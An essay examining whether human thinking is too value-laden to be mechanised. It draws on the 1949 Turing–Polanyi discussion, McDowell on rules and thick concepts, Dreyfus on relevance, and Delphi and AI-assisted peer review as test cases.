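# Is Human Thinking Too Value-Laden to Be Mechanised? The Sceptics' Arguments and the Replies of AI Researchers

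## What is the argument, and what would it take to mechanise thinking?

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that people cannot think without judging what is important, relevant or worth doing. They hold that these judgements rest on what human beings know, need and live through, so a machine can neither fully reproduce human thinking nor surpass it. Many AI researchers disagree. They expect that people can describe human intelligence, have machines learn it, or copy it from the brain, well enough for a machine to match it. Some of them think a machine could outdo people without sharing their values at all. The mathematician Alan Turing and Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, took opposite sides at a discussion in Manchester in 1949, and the dispute continues.

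Refereeing a scientific paper is an ordinary example of the thinking at issue. A journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who read it and advise whether to publish. Even the checking requires judgement, because a referee has limited time and must decide what to check. Under the *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, referees of theoretical papers need not "verify every line" but should examine the core arguments closely enough to be confident of the results. The referee has to judge which arguments are core and how closely to examine them.

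The referee must also decide how much evidence is enough, and the standard depends on the kind of paper. A theoretical paper needs no experiments. A paper with a highly novel idea may go beyond what its authors can test in one study, provided its claims still have strong support. NeurIPS does not put a number on "strong". Finally, the referee must judge whether the question was worth asking. NeurIPS does not count a negative result as significant if it concerns something few people would need or want, even if the proof is sound.

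Some journals try to do without that last judgement. Under PLOS ONE's *Guidelines for Reviewers*, referees assess whether a paper is technically rigorous and ethically acceptable, not whether it is important enough to publish. Readers judge its importance after publication. Referees must still judge whether the authors describe their experiments in sufficient detail and whether the data support the conclusions. The advice on writing the review still includes considering how significant the main claims are for the discipline.

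All these decisions are value judgements. A value judgement is a judgement that something is good, important, relevant or worth doing, rather than a report of fact. For example, a mathematician who says that a proof is twelve pages long is reporting a fact, but she makes a value judgement if she says that its fourth lemma deserves an afternoon of checking. An activity is value-laden if nobody can carry it out without making such judgements. Because this definition is broad, it is fairly easy to find value judgements everywhere in thinking, but correspondingly harder to show that all of them need something specially human.

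Most of a referee's value judgements draw on epistemic values, the qualities by which people judge beliefs and theories as knowledge, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope. Referees also use moral values, which concern how people ought to act and treat one another, for instance when they check that an experiment on patients met the ethical rules. Sometimes a single decision involves both. A referee who asks whether a drug trial has enough evidence behind it may well be thinking of the patients who would take a useless drug.

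Many ordinary words express thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Calling an act "wrong" only condemns it, but calling it "cruel" also conveys something of what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* includes examples used to assess thinkers, such as "open-minded" and "gullible", and referees use such concepts when they call a proof elegant or an experiment careless. "Intelligent" is also a thick concept, which may partly explain why measurements alone so rarely settle whether a machine should be called intelligent.

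Much of the dispute also depends on the term "codifiable". An activity is codifiable if people can state explicit rules for it that settle every case without further judgement. Long division is codifiable, but McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, denied that a mature moral outlook is. He argued that however subtle the person who drew up the code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". In his example, being kind usually means sparing people's feelings, but sometimes another person's rights matter more, and a kind person can tell when. Aristotle already held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*. McDowell was writing about ethics, not computers, so it takes a further argument to apply his point to refereeing, or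 to thinking in general.

### Rules, learning and copying the brain

To mechanise an activity is to have a machine do it, and people have proposed three quite different routes.

One way to mechanise thinking is to write rules. Programmers work out the steps of a task and write them down, as they do for software that calculates income tax. To mechanise refereeing this way, somebody would have to write out what makes a question matter. If refereeing cannot be codified, any such rules will fail in some cases, although they might still be good enough for most papers.

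Another route is learning, in which programmers write a procedure that lets the machine adjust itself to examples or to the outcomes of its own attempts. They might give it many thousands of old manuscripts with the referees' verdicts and let it adjust until its own verdicts come close. Nobody has to state what a good paper is, but human value judgements still enter through the referees' verdicts, the choice of examples and the decision about what counts as success.

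The last route is to copy the brain. Engineers would measure a brain's structure and activity in enough detail to run a working simulation of it. They would need an accurate description of neurons and their connections, but would not have to describe good judgement. Nobody has yet done this for a human brain.

Working systems can mix the routes, with the procedure written by hand and the judgement learned. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed 22,977 papers submitted to AAAI-26, another large AI conference. The designers set the order of work. Following separate instructions, the system looked for faults in a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. To judge each paper, the system relied on a language model, a program that had learned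 from text.

### The sceptical argument

Put as strongly and as explicitly as possible, the case against mechanised thinking has four steps.

1. The value premise: thinking involves value judgements at every step.
2. The dependence premise: these judgements depend on human knowledge, needs and ways of life.
3. The specification premise: nobody can specify what so depends fully enough for a machine.
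4. The performance inference: because machines cannot fully reproduce human thinking, they will not outperform people.

This is a reconstruction, and few sceptics assert all four steps. Polanyi argued that people know much that they cannot state, which supports the specification premise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus relied more on the dependence premise, because he thought that people's sense of what is relevant comes from their bodies and needs. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, worried less about how well machines would perform than about which decisions people should hand to them. Dreyfus and Polanyi could therefore be right even if the performance inference fails, and their arguments do not settle whether a machine could do a referee's job better than a human referee.

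In the case of refereeing, the sceptics argue that a referee cannot review a paper without deciding what matters. She can decide because she has done research herself, knows what her colleagues are struggling with, and lives in a society that wants some problems solved more than others. No list of instructions could contain all that, so a machine referee will lack part of what she has. So far, the conclusion is only that the machine does not think as she does. To conclude that its reviews will also be worse, the sceptics must assume, roughly, that no other way of working leads to reviews as good as hers. A pocket calculator does not do sums as people do them, and nobody concludes that it must be bad at sums. Whether refereeing resembles arithmetic in this respect is one of the main things in dispute.

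The specification premise also means something different for each route to mechanisation. For written rules, it means that judgement cannot be codified. For learning, the sceptic has to make a stronger claim, that no collection of examples and no measure of success conveys what people go by when they judge. For copying the brain, the sceptic would have to say that even a complete physical description leaves out something judgement needs.

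### The claim on the other side

The classic statement of the opposing view is *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). In August 1955 four researchers sought funding for a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name and its start as a field. They based the proposal on the conjecture, offered without proof, that every aspect of learning and every other feature of intelligence could in principle be "so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. They thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs", not the capacity of the machines of the day. They also suggested that much of human thought consists of handling words by rules, some for reasoning and some for guessing, but admitted that nobody had formulated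 the idea very precisely.

Twenty years later Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had built some of the first reasoning programs, turned this outlook into a definite hypothesis in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy those expressions. An expression may stand for an object, meaning the system can use it to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on the object. It may also stand for a process, which the system can then carry out. Ordinary general-purpose computers come very close to this definition. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

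"Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. By "general intelligent action" Newell and Simon meant behaviour of the same scope as human behaviour, which suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. They took the ends as given and measured intelligence by how well a system achieves them. The hypothesis doesn't explain where the ends come from, which a sceptic about values will want to know.

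They compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease because both are short, general statements that only evidence can support, and they granted that theirs "could indeed be false". They also distinguished it from the weaker, more familiar argument that a universal computer can carry out any physically realisable computation, "provided that it is specified". According to the specification premise, in effect, no one can meet that condition for human judgement.

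### Describing a skill and learning it

McCarthy and colleagues' conjecture depends on describing intelligence precisely, and for decades much of AI research consisted of attempts to write such descriptions. Most AI today works differently. Researchers describe the learning procedure exactly, run it, and obtain a network of billions of numbers that does the task. Read generously, the conjecture covers this too, since the four men hoped to describe learning and their proposal listed networks of artificial neurons among its topics. But nobody has described the skill itself in terms that a person could read and apply. A machine might therefore learn to referee well from examples even if refereeing is not codifiable, so its success would not show that refereeing is codifiable. Newell and Simon's hypothesis is harder to reconcile with these networks, because people disagree about whether a network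 of unlabelled numbers is a symbol system at all. If it is not, a network with general intelligence would refute their claim that a symbol system is necessary for general intelligence.

Language models, the programs behind current chatbots, are the main case. Developers usually train one in three stages. In the first, the network predicts the next word or fragment of a word at each point in a huge collection of text. Its penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The training program then shifts every number in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of passages. To predict text well, a network has to pick up grammar, facts, and regularities in how people praise, blame and rank things.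 In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers from the model and mark the better one. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The third stage uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematical problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The balance between the stages varies from company to company, and the stages overlap.

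The source of guidance differs at each stage. Training by prediction draws on judgements that people have already put into writing, and training by ratings draws on the raters' preferences. With checkable tasks, the guidance comes from the result, though people choose the tasks and the test for success. McCarthy and colleagues described such tasks in 1955, when they called a problem well-defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. A machine can check a proof written in a formal language, but nobody has found a test for whether the theorem is important. Reinforcement learning, the general method of training by reward, also uses a potentially confusing term, "value function", for an estimate of how much future reward to expect from a situation. Whether a machine that computes one is making value judgements is a separate, philosophical question.

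### Where the replies strike

People who reject the sceptical conclusion dispute different premises. Those who believe in a value-free method for weighing evidence deny the value premise, at least for science. Others accept that thinking is value-laden but deny the dependence premise. They think a machine could take its sense of what matters from human writing without having human needs, or could have motives of its own that serve the same purpose. Against the specification premise, Turing doubted that anyone could know there are no rules of human behaviour left to find. The appeals to learning and to copying the brain are also replies to this premise. Some sceptical philosophers have tried to reach the conclusion without mentioning values, using theorems about what formal systems cannot prove.

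The remaining researchers concede that machines may never think as people do and reject only the performance inference. Many of them rely on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Others point to training on outcomes, which is not obviously limited to what people already know. The results of the AAAI-26 review pilot are a small piece of evidence for this group's view. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who volunteered and so may not be typical. Respondents rated the machine's reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, and the widest gap, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors. They also found the machine more inclined to overemphasise minor issues, and some wrote that it had trouble telling which faults were serious. Someone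 who accepts the value premise would look for this kind of weakness, although human referees have it too. The system gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no referees, so the pilot did not test whether a machine could decide what to publish.

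## Can human judgement be written down as rules or learned from examples?

On 27 October 1949 Dorothy Emmet, a philosopher at the University of Manchester, brought together mathematicians, brain scientists and Michael Polanyi to discuss the mind and the computing machine. Turing and Max Newman, the professor of pure mathematics, also worked at Manchester. A member of the philosophy department took minutes, since published under the names of Turing and others as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. The minutes are a rough draft that reduces most speeches to a sentence or two, so they are a better guide to what people argued than to the words they used.

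Polanyi had written out his case six weeks earlier, in a statement that Blum (2010) prints from the archives in *Michael Polanyi*. He based part of it on Gödel's theorems about what formal systems cannot prove. His discussion of judgement began with the courts, where reformers in France and Switzerland had repeatedly tried to take away judges' discretion and make them apply the law strictly. They failed, Polanyi wrote, because a system of interpretations always grew up around the codes. No explicit rule can guarantee that people will apply it sensibly to the case in front of them.

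Polanyi took his general argument from Kant. If people needed a further rule to tell them when a rule applies, that rule would need another, and so on. At some point a person simply has to see that a case falls under a rule. Kant called this ability judgement, a talent that "cannot be taught, but must be practised". Polanyi concluded that because nobody can teach judgement, nobody can build it into a machine.

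Kant's regress is a good argument that written rules cannot fully specify how to apply them, but a weaker argument that machines cannot apply rules. A computer does not need a further instruction telling it how to carry out the present one. Its circuits just carry it out, and a referee's brain may well work in the same way. Polanyi also passed over the second half of Kant's phrase. If people acquire judgement by practice, could a machine do the same? Polanyi assumed that a computing machine can only follow a formalised procedure, handling symbols by exact rules. That is true even of a machine that learns, but its exact rules specify how it learns, not how to apply the law or to referee.

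### "Unspecifiable"

Newman was the first to answer Polanyi at the meeting. He said that logic could not solve the problem, and that those who set the mind apart were relying on a belief that a machine cannot do anything radically new. He wanted people to investigate that belief experimentally. He was interested in whether a machine could produce Gödel's original paper, which seemed to need "an original set of syntheses".

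Turing gave his main answer later in the evening. He described a man doing an addition on a blackboard, who consciously follows some method while a neural mechanism operates in him unconsciously. Turing wanted to keep these two sets of rules separate. Polanyi took him to be suggesting that everything the mind does with meaning could eventually be specified, and objected that a mind, unlike a machine, is not fully specifiable. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said that nobody could find out the programme inserted into even quite a simple machine, and that "we are in the same position as regards the brain".

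Polanyi did not concede. He said that anyone who specifies a mind relies on elements that remain unspecified, and that accepting someone as a person means accepting unspecified functions in them. Wolfe Mays, who attended the discussion, later complained that Turing had replaced the mind with the brain. In a remark that Blum quotes, Mays pointed out that Polanyi had called only the mind unspecifiable. Mays was probably right about what Polanyi meant. But if a complete description of the brain is possible, and a copy built from it would write the same referee reports, then leaving the referee's mind unspecified makes no difference to the reports. Polanyi would have had to argue that the copy's reports would be worse, or that they would not count as judgements at all.

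His book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) mostly supports the latter. It also develops his account of tacit knowledge, meaning what people know but cannot put into words. His best-known example is cycling. A rider who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, so that the bicycle swings into a curve and the rider comes upright again. For a given angle of lean, the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it does not help anybody to ride. Polanyi thought much of science relied on this kind of knowledge. Apprentices learn the rules of an art by watching a master, including rules the master does not know he follows.

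Scientists also have to make what Polanyi called personal appraisals. They decide whether a regularity is real or a coincidence, and whether a result has scientific value, which for Polanyi depended on its accuracy, depth and the interest of its subject matter. They make these appraisals with some passion and take responsibility for them. He extended the point to formal proof, where somebody has to recognise the symbols, take the axioms to assert something and accept the proof as showing something. He wrote that it was legitimate to reduce such informal operations, but "nonsensical to aim at the total elimination of our personal participation".

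Polanyi's bicycle shows that people can do things they cannot explain, but it is a poor example for a sceptic about machines. Engineers can build a formula like Polanyi's into a controller, and they have built bicycles that balance themselves. His remarks on proof are less open to counterexamples because they concern who is responsible for a conclusion and who understands it, but for the same reason they imply very little about how well a machine would perform.

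### Turing's answer in print

A year after the meeting, Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Hodges, in *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine*, counts the Manchester discussion among the things that stimulated it. In the paper Turing took up the "argument from informality of behaviour", which holds that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. For example, a driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault may turn on both together. Perhaps it is safest to stop, but stopping may cause some further difficulty later. Turing agreed that no set of rules would cover everything.

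He disagreed with the conclusion people drew from it. As he reconstructed the argument, if each person had a definite set of rules of conduct to live by, people would be no better than machines; there are no such rules; so people are not machines. This is a fallacy. If rain makes the street wet and it is not raining, the street may still be wet because someone has washed it.

Turing suspected that his opponents were confusing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, and his example was that if you pinch a man he will squeak. If there were no laws of behaviour, it would follow that people are not machines. But failing to find a complete set of rules of conduct is no evidence that there are no laws of behaviour. We can look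 for those laws only by scientific observation, and Turing could think of no circumstances in which someone could say that they had searched enough and there were none.

He backed this up with a short programme on the Manchester computer that took in one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict what it would do with a new number. The machine was completely rule-governed, yet an observer could watch it for years without finding the rule. He had made the same point to Polanyi, but this time he used a machine that anyone could have tried.

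As a reply to the claim that machines cannot judge because people have no rulebook, this seems to me decisive.

Laws of behaviour might exist and still be hopelessly hard to find, so Turing suggested a way to build a machine with judgement without finding them. He estimated that about sixty people, programming steadily for fifty years, might produce an adult mind by hand if none of their work had to be thrown away. He preferred to build something like a child's mind and teach it. A teacher would send the machine signals of reward and punishment, making it more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward and less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment. He had tried this on a small scale and taught a machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine.

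When a machine is taught, the teacher still makes the value judgements. In a 1939 paper on systems of logic, Turing described the mathematician's work as deciding which propositions are true. In a footnote that Blum points to, he said he was leaving aside the "most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others". A referee needs that faculty, and whether a machine can learn it from a teacher depends on what examples can convey.

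### What cruel acts have in common

McDowell gives the sceptic a reason to think that examples convey less than they seem to. In 1979 he borrowed Wittgenstein's case of a pupil who learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on without a mistake. After 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008, and he sincerely believes that he is carrying on as before. His answers up to 1000 fit both the ordinary rule and whatever he turns out to have been doing, and no finite series of examples rules out every odd continuation.

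McDowell thought people are right to be confident that their neighbours will continue a number series as they do, and will not start writing 1004. He denied that this confidence comes from a rule operating mechanically inside each person. Following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, he attributed it to people's shared interests, feelings, sense of humour and sense of what is similar to what. On his view even arithmetic depends on this background, so depending on it openly does not count against a moral judgement. A child learning to be kind hears about a few cases, with some talk of why kindness called for a particular act, and can then handle new ones. McDowell thought it would be more mysterious if the child had guessed a universal formula from so little.

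What the child acquires, in his account, is largely a sense of which fact matters. Someone is about to leave for a party and learns that a friend is in trouble and could do with comfort. Several facts about the evening might move her, and a kind person sees the friend's trouble as the one to act on. No ranking of concerns drawn up in advance will pick out the right fact every time. (Whether seeing what matters takes human needs as well as human training is a further dispute.)

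In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell turned this into a claim about evaluative words. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that McDowell was arguing against the view that a thick concept, such as cruelty, splits into a description and an attitude, so that an outsider could learn the description alone. A blow can be cruel, and so can a joke, a silence, or a promise made to someone who will believe it. According to McDowell, even if we listed everything that people rightly call cruel and described each item in neutral terms, there might be no way, in those terms, to group just these items together. Someone who did not see the point of calling things cruel could study the list indefinitely and still not know what to add to it. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of the evaluative.

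If cruelty is shapeless, a programmer who tries to define it in neutral terms will fail. But McDowell said only that there may be no neutral grouping, and philosophers have made little progress in showing that there is none. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen found no direct argument for the thesis in the literature, and the strongest conclusion he had seen anyone openly defend was that it may, for all we know, be true. The thesis is false if cruel acts fall into any neutral pattern, even one too complicated for anyone to put into words.

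Väyrynen himself argues that shapelessness, if it exists, is not specific to values. The things that count as pain, or as beliefs, may also have nothing in common that someone could describe without using those words. This weakens the sceptic's position a good deal. Nobody has a satisfactory geometrical definition of a chair, yet image-recognition programs have sorted photographs of chairs quite well for years. Either chairs do have a shape in the philosophers' sense, or a machine can recognise things that have none.

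### The pattern reply

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), the philosophers Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that there has to be a pattern. They started from how facts change our moral verdicts. We hear that somebody broke a promise and think it wrong. We learn that she broke it to save a life, and change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we think it wrong again. Each time, our verdict changes only because the description of the act has changed.

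Their main argument, which Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out in order to resist it, runs roughly like this:

1. People learn a concept from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met, and they largely agree.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which people have latched on to.

The common feature need not be simple. Suppose there were only four games. The first and second share a feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. No single feature is shared by all four, but each game has F1, F2 or F3. Any random set of objects has something in common in this trivial sense, since each object is either this one or that one, so the pattern is useful only if it also sorts new cases correctly. Jackson, Pettit and Smith added that if right actions had nothing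 in common in plain factual terms, our agreement about them would be incredible, because we would be responding to what they called a mess.

Tsu collects several objections, including Jay Garfield's that people could learn a pattern only if it were fairly short and clear, in which case somebody should have written it down by now. This is hard to maintain because trained networks pick up regularities that nobody has managed to state, and human brains may do the same.

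Other objections offer rival accounts of how people learn. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognise a penguin as a bird than a robin. This suggests that they compare things with typical examples instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. The philosopher John Horty thinks that people learn generalisations with exceptions, such as that birds fly, together with a sense of when to drop them. On either account, Tsu would not have to admit that every case shares a feature. But these accounts don't give much support to doubts about machines, because a program can store typical examples and generalisations with exceptions as well as strict definitions.

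The objection closest to McDowell is that the pattern lies in our responses. Tsu's example is an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. People who share his culture see this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances, notice exactly what they have in common, and still not understand why they are pious. On this view, what unites pious acts is how people with a certain form of life respond to them.

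McDowell could be right about where the pattern lies and a machine could still find it. Human responses are also events in the world, and people have left an enormous written record of them. A machine could learn to predict which acts a community would call pious even if the acts had nothing in common, so long as the responses were regular enough to learn. McDowell's view might even explain why networks trained on human writing did better than programs with hand-written definitions, because the writing comes from people who share the outlook that the definitions were supposed to do without.

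The problem of the pupil who writes 1004 remains. A network's training examples are consistent with countless ways of continuing, and which one it learns depends on its design and training procedure. People have similar nervous systems and upbringings, which lead them to continue in roughly the same way. A network may continue differently, and tests on familiar kinds of case will not reveal this. Knowing what people call cruel is also different from knowing why it matters to call things cruel. When people began to argue that long solitary confinement is cruel, they could not appeal to established usage, which they wanted to change, so they appealed to the purpose of the word. A machine that had learned only the established usage would not have classed such confinement as cruel.

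### Delphi

In October 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, released Delphi, a system that comes close to a direct test of whether human judgement can be learned from examples. They trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements about everyday situations, without giving it a moral theory. The examples came from existing collections, for which researchers had paid crowdworkers to judge short descriptions, many of them drawn from advice columns and online forums. A user typed in an action and received a verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

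Human raters accepted up to 92.1% of Delphi's verdicts on situations outside its training examples. They accepted 52.3% of those from GPT-3, a much larger general-purpose model that had no special training. Delphi could also combine considerations in ways that look a lot like McDowell's sense of which fact matters. Its verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save your child is okay, and killing a bear to please your child is wrong. It also rejected exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child. Nobody had written the long list of rules it would take to get all of these right.

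This is fairly good evidence for the pattern reply, but the people who wrote the descriptions had already decided what was worth mentioning. A phrase like "spreading fake news" contains much of the judgement before the machine processes it. Delphi showed that a network can get from a human description to a human verdict, but McDowell's outsider has to start from neutral facts, which is harder.

The public soon found cases where Delphi's answers differed from most people's judgements. It said that you should commit genocide if it made everybody happy, and it ranked some groups of people as morally more acceptable than others. The genocide answer is more relevant to this argument. Making everybody happy usually counts in favour of an action, and Delphi had evidently learned to give the phrase a lot of weight, but someone who understood why happiness matters would notice that "everybody" includes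 the victims. Delphi's 92.1% score didn't reveal this problem because the test situations were similar to the training examples, few of which involved genocide.

Some critics thought better accuracy would not have helped. Zeerak Talat and colleagues, in a response published within weeks, objected that Delphi turned the opinions of crowdworkers into what looked like moral rulings. A prediction of what most raters would say describes the raters' opinions, and it hides disagreement on contested questions. Jiang and colleagues answered that they meant to describe people's judgements and had never offered Delphi as an authority. In the 2025 journal version, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they acknowledged its biases and inconsistencies and proposed combining what a system learns from examples with explicit moral constraints, which would bring back some rules as a check on learned judgement.

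Delphi's scores are now out of date, and so is the gap between it and general-purpose models. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5, which was not built to make moral judgements, rated 464 moral scenarios in a way that closely matched people's average ratings, with a correlation of 0.95. Developers had tuned GPT-3.5 on human ratings of its answers, so size alone does not explain its improvement over GPT-3. The scenarios came from published psychology studies, and the model may have seen some of them in training.

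Even a clean test of this sort would mostly measure how well a model matches judgements people have already made. To find out whether it can judge new kinds of case, researchers would need cases that nobody has yet judged, which have no agreed answers to mark it against. They could ask a panel of people, but the panel might split, as people did over solitary confinement. The model's verdict would then be one more opinion, and people would have to judge it by the reasons the model gave.

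## Does knowing what matters depend on having human needs?

Delphi worked from descriptions in which people had already left out most irrelevant facts. A thinker without such a description faces endlessly many facts, and she must ignore nearly all of them without examining each one first. Philosophers call this the frame problem, a name they borrowed from a narrower problem in logic.

In 1969 John McCarthy, one of the four men behind the Dartmouth proposal, and Patrick Hayes described the narrower problem. Suppose someone asks a household robot that reasons in logic to carry a full mug of tea from the kitchen to the study. Its programmers have told it that carrying a mug changes where the mug is, but not that it leaves the colour of the walls unchanged, so the robot cannot prove that the walls will still be white when it arrives. With 50 kinds of action and 200 properties that might change,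 the programmers could have to write 10,000 statements, nearly all of them to specify that an action leaves a property unchanged. Logicians have since found neater ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

The robot still has to work out what to think about. The wet hall floor matters because the mug is full and the robot might slip. The open study window probably doesn't matter, unless there are papers on the desk and the robot is about to open the door. If the robot knows only 1,000 facts, it could test each one for relevance. But facts often matter only in combination, and 1,000 facts make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A person with a mug of tea just walks round the wet patch. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that was still adding to its list of things to ignore when a bomb went off.

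### A day at the races

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that no fact is relevant in itself. For example, the weight of the pieces never matters in a game of chess, but it may matter to someone who manufactures chess sets. His main example, which the philosopher Charles Taylor elaborated, is betting on horses. A machine that considered only the facts on a racing form, such as the horse's age, jockey and past performance, might do better than the average bettor. But other facts may affect the result. The horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have quarrelled with the owner or lost his mother the day before. People do not foresee all these possibilities, but they can recognise that such a fact matters when they come across it.

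A programmer who stores this kind of knowledge and labels it for later use won't anticipate every use. Nobody who records that people often do less than their best after a bereavement will think to file it under "horse racing", because it bears on endlessly many other things too. If the machine searches under the jockey's name instead, it also finds that his second cousin has become dogcatcher in another city, and must work out whether this affects the race. It would never finish checking everything, and if it leaves out whole classes of fact to save time, it will sometimes miss what a person would have caught.

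Dreyfus argued that context can't fully explain how a machine would tell which facts matter, because the machine would first have to recognise the context. In a kitchen, it could ignore what it had stored about knives in surgery or in fights, if it could identify its surroundings. But to recognise a kitchen, it would have to pick out the relevant features of the room, which requires a broader context, and so on. The broadest context is human life as a whole, which he thought nobody could describe from outside as a set of facts. People avoid this regress, in his view, because they are always inside human life. They carry a sense of what matters from one moment to the next and use it to interpret new facts.

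### Needs that nobody can list

In the chapter "The Situation as a Function of Human Needs", Dreyfus considered an obvious remedy, which was for programmers to give the computer a list of goals with their priorities. He began his answer with Satosi Watanabe, a pattern-recognition researcher who held that "a man has values while a machine has objectives." Watanabe had shown that any two objects have as many properties in common as any other two, if every possible property counts equally. For example, if we treat every possible grouping of a swan and two ducks as a property, any two of the birds share exactly two groupings, the pair alone and all three together. So the two ducks have no more in common than a duck and the swan. We find the ducks more alike only because we give some properties more weight than others.

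This is a neat argument that even sorting birds requires a sense of what is important. It applies to machines as well as people, so any machine that sorts birds successfully must treat some features as more important than others. The argument doesn't show that this weighting has to come from needs.

Dreyfus thought that even the word "values" conceded too much, because it suggests that importance is one more property of a thing, like its hardness or colour. A programmer could add that property to the database, but the computer would then have still more facts to sort. He believed that needs and purposes shape what a person notices in the first place. Taylor gives the example of a man among thugs who immediately sees the bulge in a pocket as menacing, without first seeing a bulge and then judging it important. If this is right, the value premise should be corrected slightly to say that values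 run through all our thinking, but much of the time we make no separate judgement.

Dreyfus also denied that anyone could write the needs down, because people often find out what they need only by getting it. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he did not need before, and he then sees his earlier life as having lacked her. A list of his needs made the year before would have omitted the one he now organises his life around. This is plausible about love, but it does little to explain the racetrack example. The bettor who notices the jockey's bereavement wants to pick a winner, as he did last week, and a programmer could have listed that goal. The difficulty is explaining how having the goal leads him to the right fact.

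Dreyfus nevertheless had "no doubt" that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours, with sense organs and a body, would be intelligent. The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, in his preface to the book, quotes him as seeing no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body from "components sufficiently like those which make up a human being." Dreyfus thought that the physics, chemistry and neurophysiology of the day were not advanced enough for this, and that AI researchers were instead trying to give a digital computer adult intelligence from the start. The only route to mechanisation he firmly rejected was written rules. He left open whether a computer could begin with simple responses, as a baby does, and learn the rest, although he suspected that learning also depends on needs.

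### Two replies from the programmers

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, had already answered an earlier version of the argument, which Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), Papert accused him of misunderstanding the programs he criticised and of mistaking the shortcomings of early work for the limits of computers. Dreyfus had remarked on how badly chess programs played, and in 1967 an MIT program, Mac Hack, beat him. (Papert's name nevertheless appears in the 1972 book, among the critical readers whom Dreyfus thanks for weeding out mistakes.)

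Papert was right about early failures. In 1972 Dreyfus still cited the lack of a computer chess champion as a sign of trouble, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess is a poor test of the argument about relevance, though, because its rules settle in advance which facts can matter, and a program can ignore everything else, such as a death in its opponent's family.

McCarthy replied more directly in his 1996 review of *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of the book, where he defended programs that reason in logic. He cited research on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a program assumes something by default and withdraws the assumption if new information calls for it. Such a program could assume that a jockey will ride as well as usual unless something is abnormal, without checking for every possible mishap. McCarthy agreed that common sense was a hard problem but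 saw no reason to think it was insoluble.

Default reasoning answers the charge that a computer must examine every fact before it can act, but it doesn't specify which news makes a jockey abnormal. Somebody still has to write down that bereavement does and a cousin's election doesn't, and do the same for every other subject. The Cyc project began writing down common-sense knowledge by hand in 1984 and went on for decades, but it never produced a program with a person's general sense of what matters, so Dreyfus had the stronger argument about hand-written programs.

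### Relevance without a list

Language models learn through training which parts of a text are relevant. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. At each fragment of a text, the network computes a score s for every fragment so far and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of a fragment is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the fragments. Scores of 4, 1 and 1 become weights of about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, so the network draws most of its information from the fragment that scored 4. It repeats this many times across its layers. Training, not a programmer, determines the scores by adjusting the numbers that produce them, in the same small steps that improve the network's predictions.

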